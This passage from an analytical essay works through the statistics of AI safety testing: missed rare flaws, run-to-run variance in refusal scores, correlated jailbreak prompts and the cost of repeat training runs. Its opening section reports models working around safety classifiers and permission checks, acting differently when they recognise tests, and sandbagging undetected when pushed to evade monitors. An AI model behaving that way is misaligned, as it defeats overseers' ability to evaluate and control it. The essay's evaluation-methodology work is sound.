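The natural reply is to improve the tests. As *m* falls, *p* matters less, and a developer with a perfect test could ignore it.

For rare failures, the developer can reduce *m* by testing more. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Suppose a flaw appears in one task out of 10,000. A test with *n* tasks then misses it with probability (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which is 90% for 1,000 tasks and 5% for 30,000. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and a test of that size would miss such a flaw about 0.5% of the time. These figures assume that the test tasks resemble real use and that the grader detects every failure.

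| Chance that tests miss the flaw (*m*) | Chance that a passing model is flawed, *p* = 5% | Chance that a passing model is flawed, *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% | 27.8% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 17.6% |
| 5% | 0.26% | 2.1% |
| 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.21% |

The gap between the two recipes shrinks from 23 percentage points to about 0.2. In the bottom row, though, a passing model from the worse recipe is still about eight times as likely to be flawed as one from the better recipe. Whether that matters depends on the flaw. A developer could reasonably ignore a 0.2% chance that its model is sometimes rude, but perhaps not a 0.2% chance that it would help cause a catastrophe.

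Running more tasks also doesn't help if every test misses the flaw for the same reason. This could happen if the model recognises tests and behaves better during them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during its automated behavioural audit. In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These percentages are not estimates of *m*, because recognising a test can change a model's choice without hiding a flaw. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour.

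OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This shows that Astra can hide its abilities, but not that it tends to. In OpenAI's ordinary alignment tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. A week after publishing the results, the company added a caution that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

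Suppose a fifth of flawed models would pass every behavioural test. Then *m* can't fall below 0.2, and a passing model from the 30% recipe still has at least a 7.9% chance of being flawed, however many tasks the developer adds. Tests that examine a model's internals might lower that floor. If they don't, the developer could learn more by testing other runs of the recipe, since behavioural tests could still expose up to four fifths of the flawed models and so help estimate *p*.

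## The view that a safety score is one draw from a spread no one can remove

The chance that a released model has a hidden flaw depends partly on how often its recipe would produce flawed models in runs the developer never made. Most comparisons between training methods also depend on such runs. For these purposes, having one model is a lot like having only one sky to observe in cosmology. The argument that cosmic variance carries over to training runs appears to be unpublished, but its parts are all standard.

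On this view, a model's weights are one outcome of a random process. Testers can learn a great deal about that outcome, but not how far it lies from the average, because all their results come from the same draw. A safety score used to judge the training recipe therefore has a minimum error that more testing of the same model can't reduce.

### Matching the errors

| Measuring the sky | Testing a model | What reduces the error |
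|---|---|---|
| Instrument noise | Randomness in the sampled answers | Observing the same sky for longer, or sampling more answers to the same prompts |
| Sample variance | A limited set of prompts | Observing more sky, or using more prompts |
| Cosmic variance | A single training run | Neither more observation nor more testing |

Instrument noise in cosmology closely resembles the randomness in a model's sampled answers, because both average out over repeated measurements. Cosmologists compare independent maps of the same sky, and testers can ask the same model the same question many times.

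The analogy between sample variance and model testing is weaker. Under the rule from Scott and colleagues, partial coverage multiplies the cosmic variance, so the two errors always rise and fall together. In a model test, the errors have separate causes and add. A recipe could produce nearly identical models and still get an imprecise score from a short list of prompts, so the error from limited prompts doesn't indicate how large the run-to-run spread is.

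The argument rests on an analogy between a single training run and a single sky. *Methods for CMB map analysis* (2024) describes an exercise in which a cosmologist takes a smooth theoretical power spectrum, generates a random map from it and measures the map's spectrum. The measured spectrum is jagged, and it differs for every new map even though the theory stays the same. Retraining a model from one recipe is much the same exercise, except that each run produces a different set of weights instead of a different map.

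### The error floor

Suppose a model refuses 90% of 900 harmful prompts. The measurement noise is then 1 percentage point. If the true scores of models from the same recipe have a standard deviation of 3 points, the error in the score as an estimate of the recipe average is

√(1² + 3²) = 3.2 points

With 90,000 prompts, the measurement noise falls to 0.1 points and the total error falls to 3.0, where it would stay even with unlimited prompts. Using a hundred times as many prompts would therefore improve the estimate by about 5%. A spread of 3 points is realistic, given that Chang and colleagues put the error of judging a recipe's jailbreak compliance from one small model at 3.44 points.

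The floor matters most when developers compare methods. Suppose one model from each of two recipes takes this 900-prompt test, and their scores differ by 4 points. If we count only measurement noise, the difference has a standard error of 1.4 points, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 0.5% of the time. If we also include the run-to-run spread, the standard error is 4.5 points, and two models from the *same* recipe would differ by at least 4 points about 37% of the time.

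Better statistics make the problem easier to overlook. Wang recommends comparing two models question by question and averaging several answers to each. On the 164-question test, this reduces the smallest difference that counts as significant from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Wang also uses 500 software tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same snapshot. With one answer per task, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive snapshots of each run raised this to 3.5. That is strong evidence that these two runs differ, but any comparison of the methods behind them is still based on only one run of each.

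The floor also differs between scores. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, trained small image classifiers ten times each and measured how much their accuracy varied. For one network, the standard deviation of accuracy on the most variable class of image was 4 times that of overall accuracy when there were 10 classes, and 23 times when there were 100. Averaging over fewer images would by itself produce ratios of about 3 and 10, so the smaller samples explain only part of the difference, and picking out the most variable class explains some of the rest. If safety scores behave similarly, a score for one category of harm will have a higher floor than an overall refusal rate.

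### Trying to repeat a run

Fixing the seed would avoid the problem if it made the recipe always give the same model, and Chang and colleagues tested whether it does. They took a language model with 1 billion parameters that another group had pretrained, and repeated the pretraining twice with the same seed. The reruns began with the same weights, and the researchers checked that the data came in the same order. All three base models then received the same safety training, with four post-training seeds each.

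The researchers measured how often each finished model complied with each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They then correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for noise in the sampled answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models had the same pattern of weak spots.

| What the two models share | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| The recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.814 |
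| The recipe and the pretraining seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same pretrained base model, with different post-training seeds | 0.985 |

Repeating the seed recovered only about 18% of the agreement that comes from sharing a base model. The change of hardware doesn't seem to explain the low figure, because the two reruns, which used the same kind of chips and the same software, correlated at 0.851 with each other, only slightly more than the 0.839 and 0.842 at which they correlated with the original.

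It isn't even clear that sharing a seed made models agree more. The first rerun correlated at 0.827 and 0.829 with models from the two other seeds, barely less than with the original it was meant to copy. On harmless prompts, models from the same seed agreed slightly less than models from different seeds. The quoted intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for the small number of base models, so I wouldn't put much weight on the difference between 0.814 and 0.844. The gap between 0.844 and 0.985 is much too large to be explained by the small number of base models.

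Chang and colleagues also trained two models that each shared only the starting weights or only the data order with an earlier run. Sharing just one of these made no detectable difference, since pairs that shared one correlated at 0.822 and pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823. This evidence is weak because the differences between these averages had standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05 when the researchers left out one base model at a time. Those errors are larger than the whole apparent benefit of sharing a seed.

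Post-training gave far more repeatable results. Chang and colleagues redid it for twelve models with the same base model and seed. The weights came out slightly different, but the patterns of compliance correlated at 0.9999. Their post-training did not include reinforcement learning, which adds randomness, so the result may not hold for the full post-training of a commercial model.

All these correlations describe *which* prompts a model fails on. Two models could fail on different prompts and have the same overall compliance rate, so we can't tell from the reruns how large the floor is for an overall safety score. The reruns do show that, with ordinary training software, the same seed and data don't produce the same model.

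### Why tiny differences grow

Each training step calculates changes to the weights from the current weights, so two slightly different networks receive slightly different changes and differ more at the next step. In Chang and colleagues' tests, runs from the same seed differed by a few parts per million after one step and by about 2% after 100. After 2,500 of 69,369 steps, the distance between the original run's weights and the first rerun's was 86% of the distance between runs with different seeds, and by the end it was 94%.

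In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen trained an image classifier twice, changing only one starting weight between runs, by the smallest amount the computer could represent. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 points after three.

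By the end of training the gap had shrunk to about 0.1 points, since both networks had learned the task, but they were still different networks. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment many times, one-bit changes produced roughly as much variation in final performance as different starting weights. Networks that differed only in rounding disagreed on 10.5% of test images, compared with 10.7% for networks with different starting weights, although the standard deviation of overall accuracy was only about 0.2 points for both groups.

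The growth depends on the network having several layers. In a single-layer network, the training error has one lowest point, and Summers and Dinneen found that a run with a one-bit change stayed close to the original throughout training. In a deeper network, the error has many low points, so a small change can lead the run to a different one.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when such a push matters. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, altered the copy slightly and finished training both on identical data with no other randomness. To see whether the two had reached different low points, they blended their weights in various proportions and checked whether the blends performed worse than the originals. At the start of training, altering a single weight was enough to separate the networks. By 0.5% of the way through, the same alterations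 had much less effect, and after the halfway point only very large alterations had any effect.

Summers and Dinneen's results suggest that a developer would need to control more than the first few steps. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes, then allowed random differences, and the final accuracy varied almost as much as when training was random from the start. Two things probably explain why their results differ from those of Kwok and colleagues. Kwok and colleagues made one alteration, while Summers and Dinneen let new differences arise at every later step, as happens with rounding in practice. Kwok and colleagues also note that two networks can reach the same low point and still give different answers to individual examples.

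The same work found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random starting weights, which helps explain why post-training was so repeatable. But more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable under fine-tuning.

### Is the spread irreducible?

Wang calls the error from a limited set of questions "irreducible", although adding questions reduces it. Whether an error is irreducible depends on what the researcher can change. Cosmic variance is irreducible because cosmologists have only one sky to observe. A developer can start another training run, and Chang and colleagues trained several. In the example, testing one model can't bring the error below 3 points. More runs would lower that floor, though for the largest models they may be prohibitively expensive. A regulator or customer who has only the published score and can't order a second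 run has no way to lower it.

The spread is impossible to remove only when the developer forecasts the next run's true score. Even if the developer has trained enough models to know the recipe average exactly, its forecast error will have a standard deviation of 3 points, because each run varies by chance. To find out the run's true score, the developer has to train the model and test it.

The difficulty of repeating a run exactly is a separate problem, and it results partly from researchers' choices. Chang and colleagues, like most researchers, left their software's settings for exact repetition off because those settings slow training. A chip works fastest when its parallel units add their results in whatever order they finish, but exact repetition requires a fixed order, so some units have to wait.

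Estimates of how much deterministic training slows a run vary widely. Zhuang and colleagues are often cited for an overhead of up to 746%, but that figure is the total computing time as a percentage of normal training time, so the slowest case took about 7.5 times as long. That case was a small image network with unusually large filters, trained on a chip from 2016. The same network took 2.4 and 2.0 times as long on two newer chips, and ten widely used networks took between 1.01 and 2.11 times as long across all three chips. All of these tests ran on single machines.

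More recent figures for language models are lower. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *DASH* that fixing the order of additions slowed one compute-heavy part of training by up to 37.9%, and that better scheduling made the fixed-order version up to 1.28 times faster. They say fixing the order in the other parts adds little overhead. *FoldAttention* (2026) gives a maximum performance loss of 25% for a newer version of the same software. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek made its whole training process exactly repeatable "with minimal performance overhead".

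Google's *Gemini* (2023) describes a "fully deterministic infrastructure" that helped engineers find faults while preparing to train its largest model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that in a later training run, Google repeated about 0.25% of steps because their results looked suspicious, and 6% of those repeats exposed faulty hardware. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition for large models is "a tractable engineering problem", although much of its evidence concerns running finished models rather than training them. So some frontier developers could probably repeat a training run exactly.

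Exactly repeating a training run with the same seed would show nothing about the spread in safety scores. If the first model refuses 94% of harmful requests and the recipe average is 97%, every exact repeat will also refuse 94%, and a careless reader might take this agreement as a sign of reliability. Zhuang and colleagues found that training repeatedly from one seed on Google's TPU chips, which always add in the same order, gave no variation in accuracy. When they varied the seed, accuracy varied about as much as on ordinary chips.

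Developers also cannot cancel out luck by giving two recipes the same seed. Changing the data changes the weights from the first step that uses the new data, and Summers and Dinneen's experiment suggests that even a tiny change in the weights effectively produces a new draw.

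## The view that one run already shows how much runs differ

A safety test often has thousands of prompts. If a model's results on those prompts are independent of one another, a developer could estimate from one run how much a second run's score is likely to differ, without training a second model. Cosmologists make a similar calculation. They can observe only one sky, but because it contains many independent parts, they can work out how far it is likely to be from the average.

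The best evidence for this comes from image classifiers. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Jordan repeated the training 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, changing only the random choices. After the longest training, 64 passes through the data, the networks classified 94.42% of 10,000 test images correctly on average. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

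To test whether the highest-scoring networks were really better, Jordan split the test images into two halves and scored every network on both. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. Nearly all of their advantage came from which images happened to be in the test, so it was measurement noise that a larger test would have removed.

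### Independent errors

Jordan explains this with an assumption called independent errors. Suppose a share p_i of all runs classify image *i* correctly. Errors are independent if a run that gets one image wrong is no more or less likely than other runs to get any other image wrong. Each image then behaves like a separate biased coin, and for a test of *n* images

variance of accuracy between runs = sum of p_i(1 − p_i) ÷ *n*²

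For example, 36.2% of runs classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of runs would have classified both correctly, and 21.83% did. Over the whole test, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149.

Jordan proves that the small excess of the measured variance over the formula's variance gives, after a tiny correction, an unbiased estimate of how much true accuracy varies between runs. True accuracy is accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. Its standard deviation was only 0.033 points. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, and found almost the same figure, 0.034 points.

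When Jordan extended training to 128 passes, two networks trained with different seeds disagreed on about 5.2% of the test images. The disagreements went in both directions and almost cancelled out in the total.

### Predicting the variation from one run

The formula for independent errors requires every p_i, and estimating those takes many runs. For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan avoided this by using calibration, a property other researchers had already observed in trained networks. Calibration means that among pictures that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% really are cats.

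Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and a share *q* of runs call a certain kind of picture a cat. By calibration, a share *q* of such pictures are cats. Runs mistake dogs for cats with probability *q*(1 − *q*), and cats for dogs with the same probability, so the error rate is 2*q*(1 − *q*). The variance between runs on one such picture is *q*(1 − *q*), which is exactly half the error rate. Averaged over the test, this gives

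variance of accuracy between runs ≈ error rate ÷ 2*n*

One trained network is enough to estimate the error rate. If it gets 10% of 10,000 pictures wrong, the formula predicts that test accuracy will vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.22 percentage points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-way tasks, covering every way to divide the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and the predictions matched the measured variation almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). For tasks with more than two answers, calibration gives only a minimum standard deviation. The minimum for the ordinary ten-class test is 0.075 points, half the measured value.

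The exact formula has a second term, the variance of true accuracy between runs. Jordan could drop it because thousands of runs had already shown that it was small. A developer who drops it when applying the formula to safety scores from one run is assuming that models from different runs hardly differ, which is what the calculation was supposed to test.

Calibration also fails when every prompt in a test is harmful. If 30% of runs refuse a certain kind of prompt, calibration would require that only 30% of those prompts deserve refusal, but all of them do. One run can then give at most an upper limit on the variance between runs. If a model refuses a share *p* of *m* prompts and results on different prompts are independent, that variance is at most about *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*. For a model that refuses 94% of 3,000 prompts, the standard deviation would be no more than 0.43 percentage points.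 This limit would be very useful if developers could trust the independence assumption.

Using many prompts to stand in for many runs relies on a version of the ergodic assumption. Cosmologists can justify their count of independent amplitudes with geometry and a partly tested theory, but no comparable theory predicts that a language model's refusals are independent. Jordan established independence for image classifiers by training a great many of them.

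### Where independence breaks down

Jordan found several situations in which true accuracy did vary. Accuracy among networks trained for only four passes through the data had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, far more than the 0.22 that independent errors would produce. Doubling the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, raised the standard deviation of measured accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points but increased the variance of true accuracy fivefold.

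Fine-tuning could also be unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Across runs, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one.

The exception closest to safety testing is distribution shift, which is testing a model on material unlike its training data. Jordan tested the 1,000 ImageNet networks on other sets of images. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.071 points on a set meant to resemble the original, and 0.179, 0.181 and 0.257 points on three deliberately different sets. The largest value came from a set of sketches, where the variance was about 57 times that on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Jordan doesn't know why shift has this effect. A jailbreak test is probably more like the sketches than the ordinary pictures, because jailbreaks are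 often deliberately unlike ordinary requests, and Chang and colleagues removed test prompts that overlapped with their safety-training data.

All these exceptions can be described with one number, the average correlation *r* between results on two different test items, measured across runs. If every item has the same variance and every pair has correlation *r*, then *m* items reduce the error only as much as a smaller number of independent ones would:

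effective number of items = *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

The effective number is *m* when *r* is zero, but it cannot exceed 1 ÷ *r* when *r* is positive, however long the test. The following figures come from applying the same idea to Jordan's measurements, using the share of the measured variance that independent errors explain.

| Training | Test items | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Standard deviation of true accuracy (points) | Effective number of items |
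|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 10,000 | 0.149 | 0.033 | about 9,500 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.52 | about 1,500 |
| Smaller BERT, fine-tuned | 1,725 | 0.80 | 0.21 | about 1,600 |
| Larger BERT, fine-tuned | 1,725 | 2.24 | 2.08 | about 240 |

For the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, *r* was only about 0.000005, but even a much larger correlation would be hard to spot by comparing items two at a time. Among nearly 50 million pairs of CIFAR-10 test images, Jordan found only five where the share of runs that got both right differed by more than 2 percentage points from what independence predicts. If *r* were 0.01, a typical pair would differ by a quarter of a point at most, but the effect on the total would still be large.

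### Testing independence on jailbreaks

Suppose a recipe's models refuse each of 3,000 harmful prompts 90% of the time on average.

| Correlation between prompts (*r*) | Effective number of prompts | Standard deviation of the refusal rate between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 750 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 97 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 6.7 |

A correlation of 0.01 is enough to make 3,000 prompts worth about 97, and a million prompts would be worth fewer than 100.

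Results on different prompts are likely to be somewhat correlated. Post-training might leave one run slightly more willing to refuse, which would shift the results on thousands of prompts in the same direction. Test sets also reuse their parts. In Chang and colleagues' test, 1,212 of the 3,212 jailbreaks combined 300 harmful requests with 91 templates, so a run vulnerable to one template could fail on many prompts. A general shift in willingness to refuse resembles the largest patterns in the microwave background, which have few independent parts.

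In Chang and colleagues' results, a single model's average compliance typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 points. If compliance on each of the 3,212 prompts had varied independently between runs, the typical difference would have been at most 0.88 points, even with the most variation possible on every prompt. The variance was therefore at least 15 times what independence allows, so the 3,212 prompts were equivalent to at most about 210 independent ones.

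Even 210 is probably too high an estimate of the effective number. Models from different pretraining runs on the same data had fairly similar weak spots, so results on individual prompts varied much less between runs than they could have. Allowing for this reduces the effective number to about 40 at most.

Errors in the automatic judge could account for part of the spread. The judge missed many refusals and put average compliance at 52.8%, but an audit against human labels lowered that to 27.8%. If the spread shrank in the same proportion, it would be 1.8 points, still more than twice the 0.8 points expected at the lower rate for prompts that vary independently. The judge could also make many prompts appear to move together if it missed one run's style of refusal more often than another's.

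Chang and colleagues' post-training seeds provide the clearest sign of a general shift. Two models built on the same base model had almost identical patterns of weak spots, and the small remaining differences, if independent, would change overall compliance by only about 0.1 points. Yet the post-training seed accounted for 19% of the variance in overall compliance across all 150 models (interval 11 to 37%). That is roughly 2 points, if the same split holds for the judge's uncorrected labels. The correlation between the models' weak spots can't show this shift because it is unaffected by a change that raises or lowers every prompt equally.

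These small models show that a developer can't assume independence just because it held for image classifiers, though they don't establish the value of *r* for a commercial model.

### Why one run cannot reveal the correlation

Jordan proves that the variance of true accuracy between runs equals the average covariance between pairs of test items. A developer who assumes that the items are uncorrelated on average is therefore already assuming that true accuracy doesn't vary between runs, and can't use that assumption as evidence for it.

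A developer also can't check the assumption that prompts are independent across runs by testing one model more thoroughly. Suppose every model from one training recipe refuses each prompt with 95% probability, while each model from a second recipe is equally likely to have a refusal rate of 95% or 85%. Across runs of the second recipe, the correlation between prompts is about 0.028, so 3,000 prompts give about as much information about the recipe's average refusal rate as 36 independent ones would. But if the developer's one run of the second recipe happens to produce a 95% model, its answers can't be distinguished from those of a model from the first recipe, because refusals are independent across prompts within either model.

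Splitting the prompts into halves wouldn't help, because both halves would give about 95%. Jordan's split test worked because Jordan had a pair of scores from each of the 60,000 networks and could see whether the two scores rose and fell together, which is impossible with the one pair from a single network. Cosmologists who compare regions within one volume face the same problem.

### What statistics allows with one observation

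Suppose the developer treats the whole test as one observation, *x*, instead of using the prompts. The usual method for putting an interval around an average estimates the spread from differences between observations, so it needs at least two. Rodríguez shows in *Confidence Intervals From One Observation* that one observation can give a finite interval for the average or for the spread, and he calls the contrary belief statistical folklore.

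The result has been known for decades. Gerard (2026), in *Constructing and extending n=1 Bayesian confidence intervals for location parameters*, traces it to a 1962 paper by Abbott and Rosenblatt. Portnoy (2019), in *Invariance, Optimality, and a 1-Observation Confidence Interval for a Normal Mean*, recalls that the statistician Charles Stein presented it to a Stanford class in 1965 as "an amusing problem". If observations follow a bell curve whose average and spread are both unknown, the interval

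*x* ± 9.7|*x*|

contains the average at least 95% of the time. (Rodríguez's formula gives a multiplier of 9.68.) The interval misses only when *x* lands much closer to zero than to the average. If the spread is small, *x* stays near the average and this almost never happens. If the spread is very large, *x* could land almost anywhere, and it is unlikely to land so close to zero. The worst case is in between, when the average is about one standard deviation from zero, and even then the chance of a miss is 5%.

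The developer can replace zero with any value *a* chosen before seeing the result, which gives *x* ± 9.7|*x* − *a*|. Suppose the developer guesses that a recipe's models refuse 90% of harmful requests on average, and then measures 94% on its one model. The interval runs from 55% to past the maximum of 100%. With the same measurement, a closer guess of 93% would have given a narrower interval, starting at 84%.

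According to *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023), intervals of this type contain the chosen value whatever the observation. No score from one run could therefore count against the developer's guess of 90%, which would have been inside the interval even if the model had refused only 40% of requests.

A better formula would hardly narrow the interval. Portnoy derived the procedure with the smallest worst-case average length for a given level of confidence. Gerard constructed a 95% interval from −9.15*x* to 10.15*x*, which matches the best possible one to about two decimal places and is less than 1% shorter than *x* ± 9.7|*x*|. Rodríguez's version, which assumes only that the distribution is symmetric with one peak, needs a multiplier of 19 instead of 9.7. Refusal rates close to 100% may not meet even that assumption, because they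 have little room to vary upwards.

Gerard applies the method to objects that entered the solar system from interstellar space. Before astronomers found any, one forecast of their average speed far from the Sun was 25 kilometres per second. The first object's speed was 26.4, and the one-observation interval for the average was 12.2 to 39.2. The next two objects had speeds of 32.3 and 58.0. With all three, a version of the method for larger samples gave an interval of 6.6 to 64.3. The interval widened with more data because the first speed happened to be close to the forecast and did not show how much the speeds varied.

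The spread is even harder to estimate. Rodríguez shows that a range from 0 to 17|*x* − *a*| contains the standard deviation at least 95% of the time. For the developer who guessed 90% and measured 94%, that range is 0 to 68 points. The upper limit exists because a very large spread would rarely produce a score so near the guess. Without further assumptions, the lower limit can't be raised above zero, because the score could have missed the guess only because the guess was wrong. To raise it even to 0.8 points, the developer would have to know beforehand that the recipe average was within 3.3 standard deviations of the guess, when the standard deviation is what the developer is trying to find out.

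### Borrowing the spread from other runs

A developer with only one run can estimate the spread before seeing the new score. This estimate is called a prior, and the resulting interval for the recipe average depends on that guess. If the spread were known exactly, the 95% interval would be the score plus or minus 1.96 times the spread, or plus or minus 6.7 points for a spread of 3.44 points.

When the spread is estimated from a few earlier runs, the multiplier has to be larger to cover the uncertainty in that estimate. If the new run has the same spread as the earlier ones and all the scores follow bell curves, the multiplier is 12.7 with two earlier runs of a single recipe, 4.3 with three, and 2.3 with ten, so the first few runs reduce it the most.

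The earlier runs needn't have the same average as the new recipe. They can even come from several recipes, as long as the developer compares each run only with others of the same recipe. Chang and colleagues did three pretraining runs for each of 25 recipes, which gives two independent comparisons per recipe and 50 in total. That is enough to bring the multiplier down to about 2.0.

The harder choice is which spread to borrow. Chang and colleagues' spread of 3.44 points came from models that complied with about half of the jailbreaks by the judge's count, and a rate near 50% can vary more than one near 94%, the new model's refusal rate. The developer could instead borrow the effective number of prompts and assume it stays at 210. The spread at 94% would then be 1.6 points and the interval plus or minus 3.2 points, less than half as wide as before. Both methods use the same data, and one new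 run can't show which is right.

An estimate of spread from one test may also be wrong for another. In Jordan's experiments, networks that scored unusually well on sketches tended to score somewhat better on another set containing many sketch-like images, but not on a third set of shifted images. A developer would do best to use the spread among runs that were measured on the same test and had similar post-training. For the largest models, the available runs will usually be of smaller models, whose spread may not carry over.

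The new score does little to correct a bad prior. If the developer has no idea what the recipe average is, the score fits every possible spread equally well, because some average would always make it typical. The test should then not change the developer's beliefs about the spread. Gerard similarly finds that, under the priors that produce the one-observation interval, one observation does not change beliefs about how many standard deviations separate the guess from the average.

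One score is more informative about the spread if the developer can predict the average. Suppose the developer is sure the recipe average is 95% and thinks a spread of 1 point and a spread of 5 points are equally likely. A score of 94% lowers the probability of the larger spread from 50% to 24%. A score of 88% makes the larger spread almost certain, but only if the prediction of 95% was right, because a recipe whose models all refuse about 88% of requests would have produced the same score.

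## The view that developers could measure the spread by paying for more runs

On this view, the run-to-run spread of a frontier model is an ordinary quantity that nobody has measured. Unlike cosmologists, who have only one universe to observe, a developer has one run of its largest model because it chose to spend its money on other things. To measure the spread, the developer can train the model again with new seeds, test every copy and calculate the standard deviation. It doesn't have to assume that prompts are independent or estimate the spread from other models.

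A second run also costs far less than developing the model did. Before the final training run, developers test ideas at many scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. A second run doesn't require repeating this work because the recipe already exists.

### What a second run would cost

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' spending on computing for research and development (R&D) went to the final training runs of their released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. Repeating every final run once would have raised each company's R&D compute spending by that same percentage, and repeating only the largest model's run would have cost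 less.

The Chinese companies disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the training costs from the number of calculations each model needed, the fraction of a chip's top speed that training achieves, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The results are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video generator, which could have cost $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out that generator's model family lowers the share to about 12%, with a 90% interval of roughly 6 to 24%.

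The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which relied on press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors, including projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch put R&D compute at $5 billion, so final runs cost about $500 million. Most of that probably went to GPT-4.5. Epoch estimated that training it took 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the geometric means of those ranges and of the rental price gives about $390 million.

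Budgets have grown since, but the newer figures are less detailed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, and still cites the 2024 estimate for the share that goes to final runs. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If final runs took a tenth of the R&D spending, repeating all of that period's final runs would have cost at least $450 million. The true share could be quite different, since all three of Epoch's estimates predate 2026.

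### What a second run would displace

The usual reply is that a developer could afford a second run but has better uses for the chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a lab that divides a fixed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra safety work must take compute either from capability research, which delays later models, or from customers, which worsens their service. In Gan's model, safety compute reduces risk by producing knowledge. To be justified, a repeat run would therefore have to produce more knowledge than the same compute would in other safety research, such as developing better tests.

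Time on the largest clusters may be harder to find than money. Repeating GPT-4.5's training on the same chips would have delayed OpenAI's next large model by three to five and a half months. Running both copies at once would have required a second cluster of the same size. Computing capacity is also scarce in general. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the number of tokens (fragments of text) that the world's chips can process grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold.

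The shortage doesn't affect every developer equally. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes brokers' accounts of startups that rented more servers than they needed. Scattered spare servers probably can't support frontier pretraining, which needs tens of thousands of connected chips, but they could handle smaller repeat runs. A developer could also repeat a large run on older chips after releasing the model. The result would come too late for the release decision, but it would show how much models from a similar recipe vary.

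Given the cost figures, I think developers can afford to repeat a frontier run. Whether they should do so depends on how much they would learn from one or two repeats.

### How many runs are enough

The error in the recipe average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so four runs give half the error of one. The spread is much harder to estimate. The table below shows the case where a developer measures a spread of 3 percentage points, assuming that the true scores follow a bell curve and measurement noise is negligible.

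| Number of runs | Error in the recipe average (points) | 95% interval for the spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.3 to 96 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.6 to 19 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.8 to 8.6 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.1 to 5.5 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 2.3 to 4.4 |

Two runs give the developer only one difference from which to estimate the spread, and two models can easily get similar results by chance even if the spread is large. Training GPT-4.5 a second time would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars and still left the spread almost unknown.

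*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports fine-tuning a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, using three seeds. The model's accuracy was 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4%. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, and the 95% interval for it ran from 2.3 to 27.7. That interval assumes the scores follow a bell curve, but two nearly equal scores and one much lower one look more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter.

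A rough estimate can still be useful. The researchers had been interpreting differences of up to 6.3 points between recipes they had run only once each. Even if the true spread were only 2.3 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 3.3 points, so a gap of 6.3 wouldn't quite reach the usual threshold for significance. They report that the seed test required one additional training run and invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

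Establishing that two recipes really do differ takes many more runs. The researchers use a standard formula for the number of runs each recipe needs if a test at the 5% significance level is to detect a true difference 90% of the time:

runs per recipe ≈ 2 × (3.24 × standard deviation ÷ difference)²

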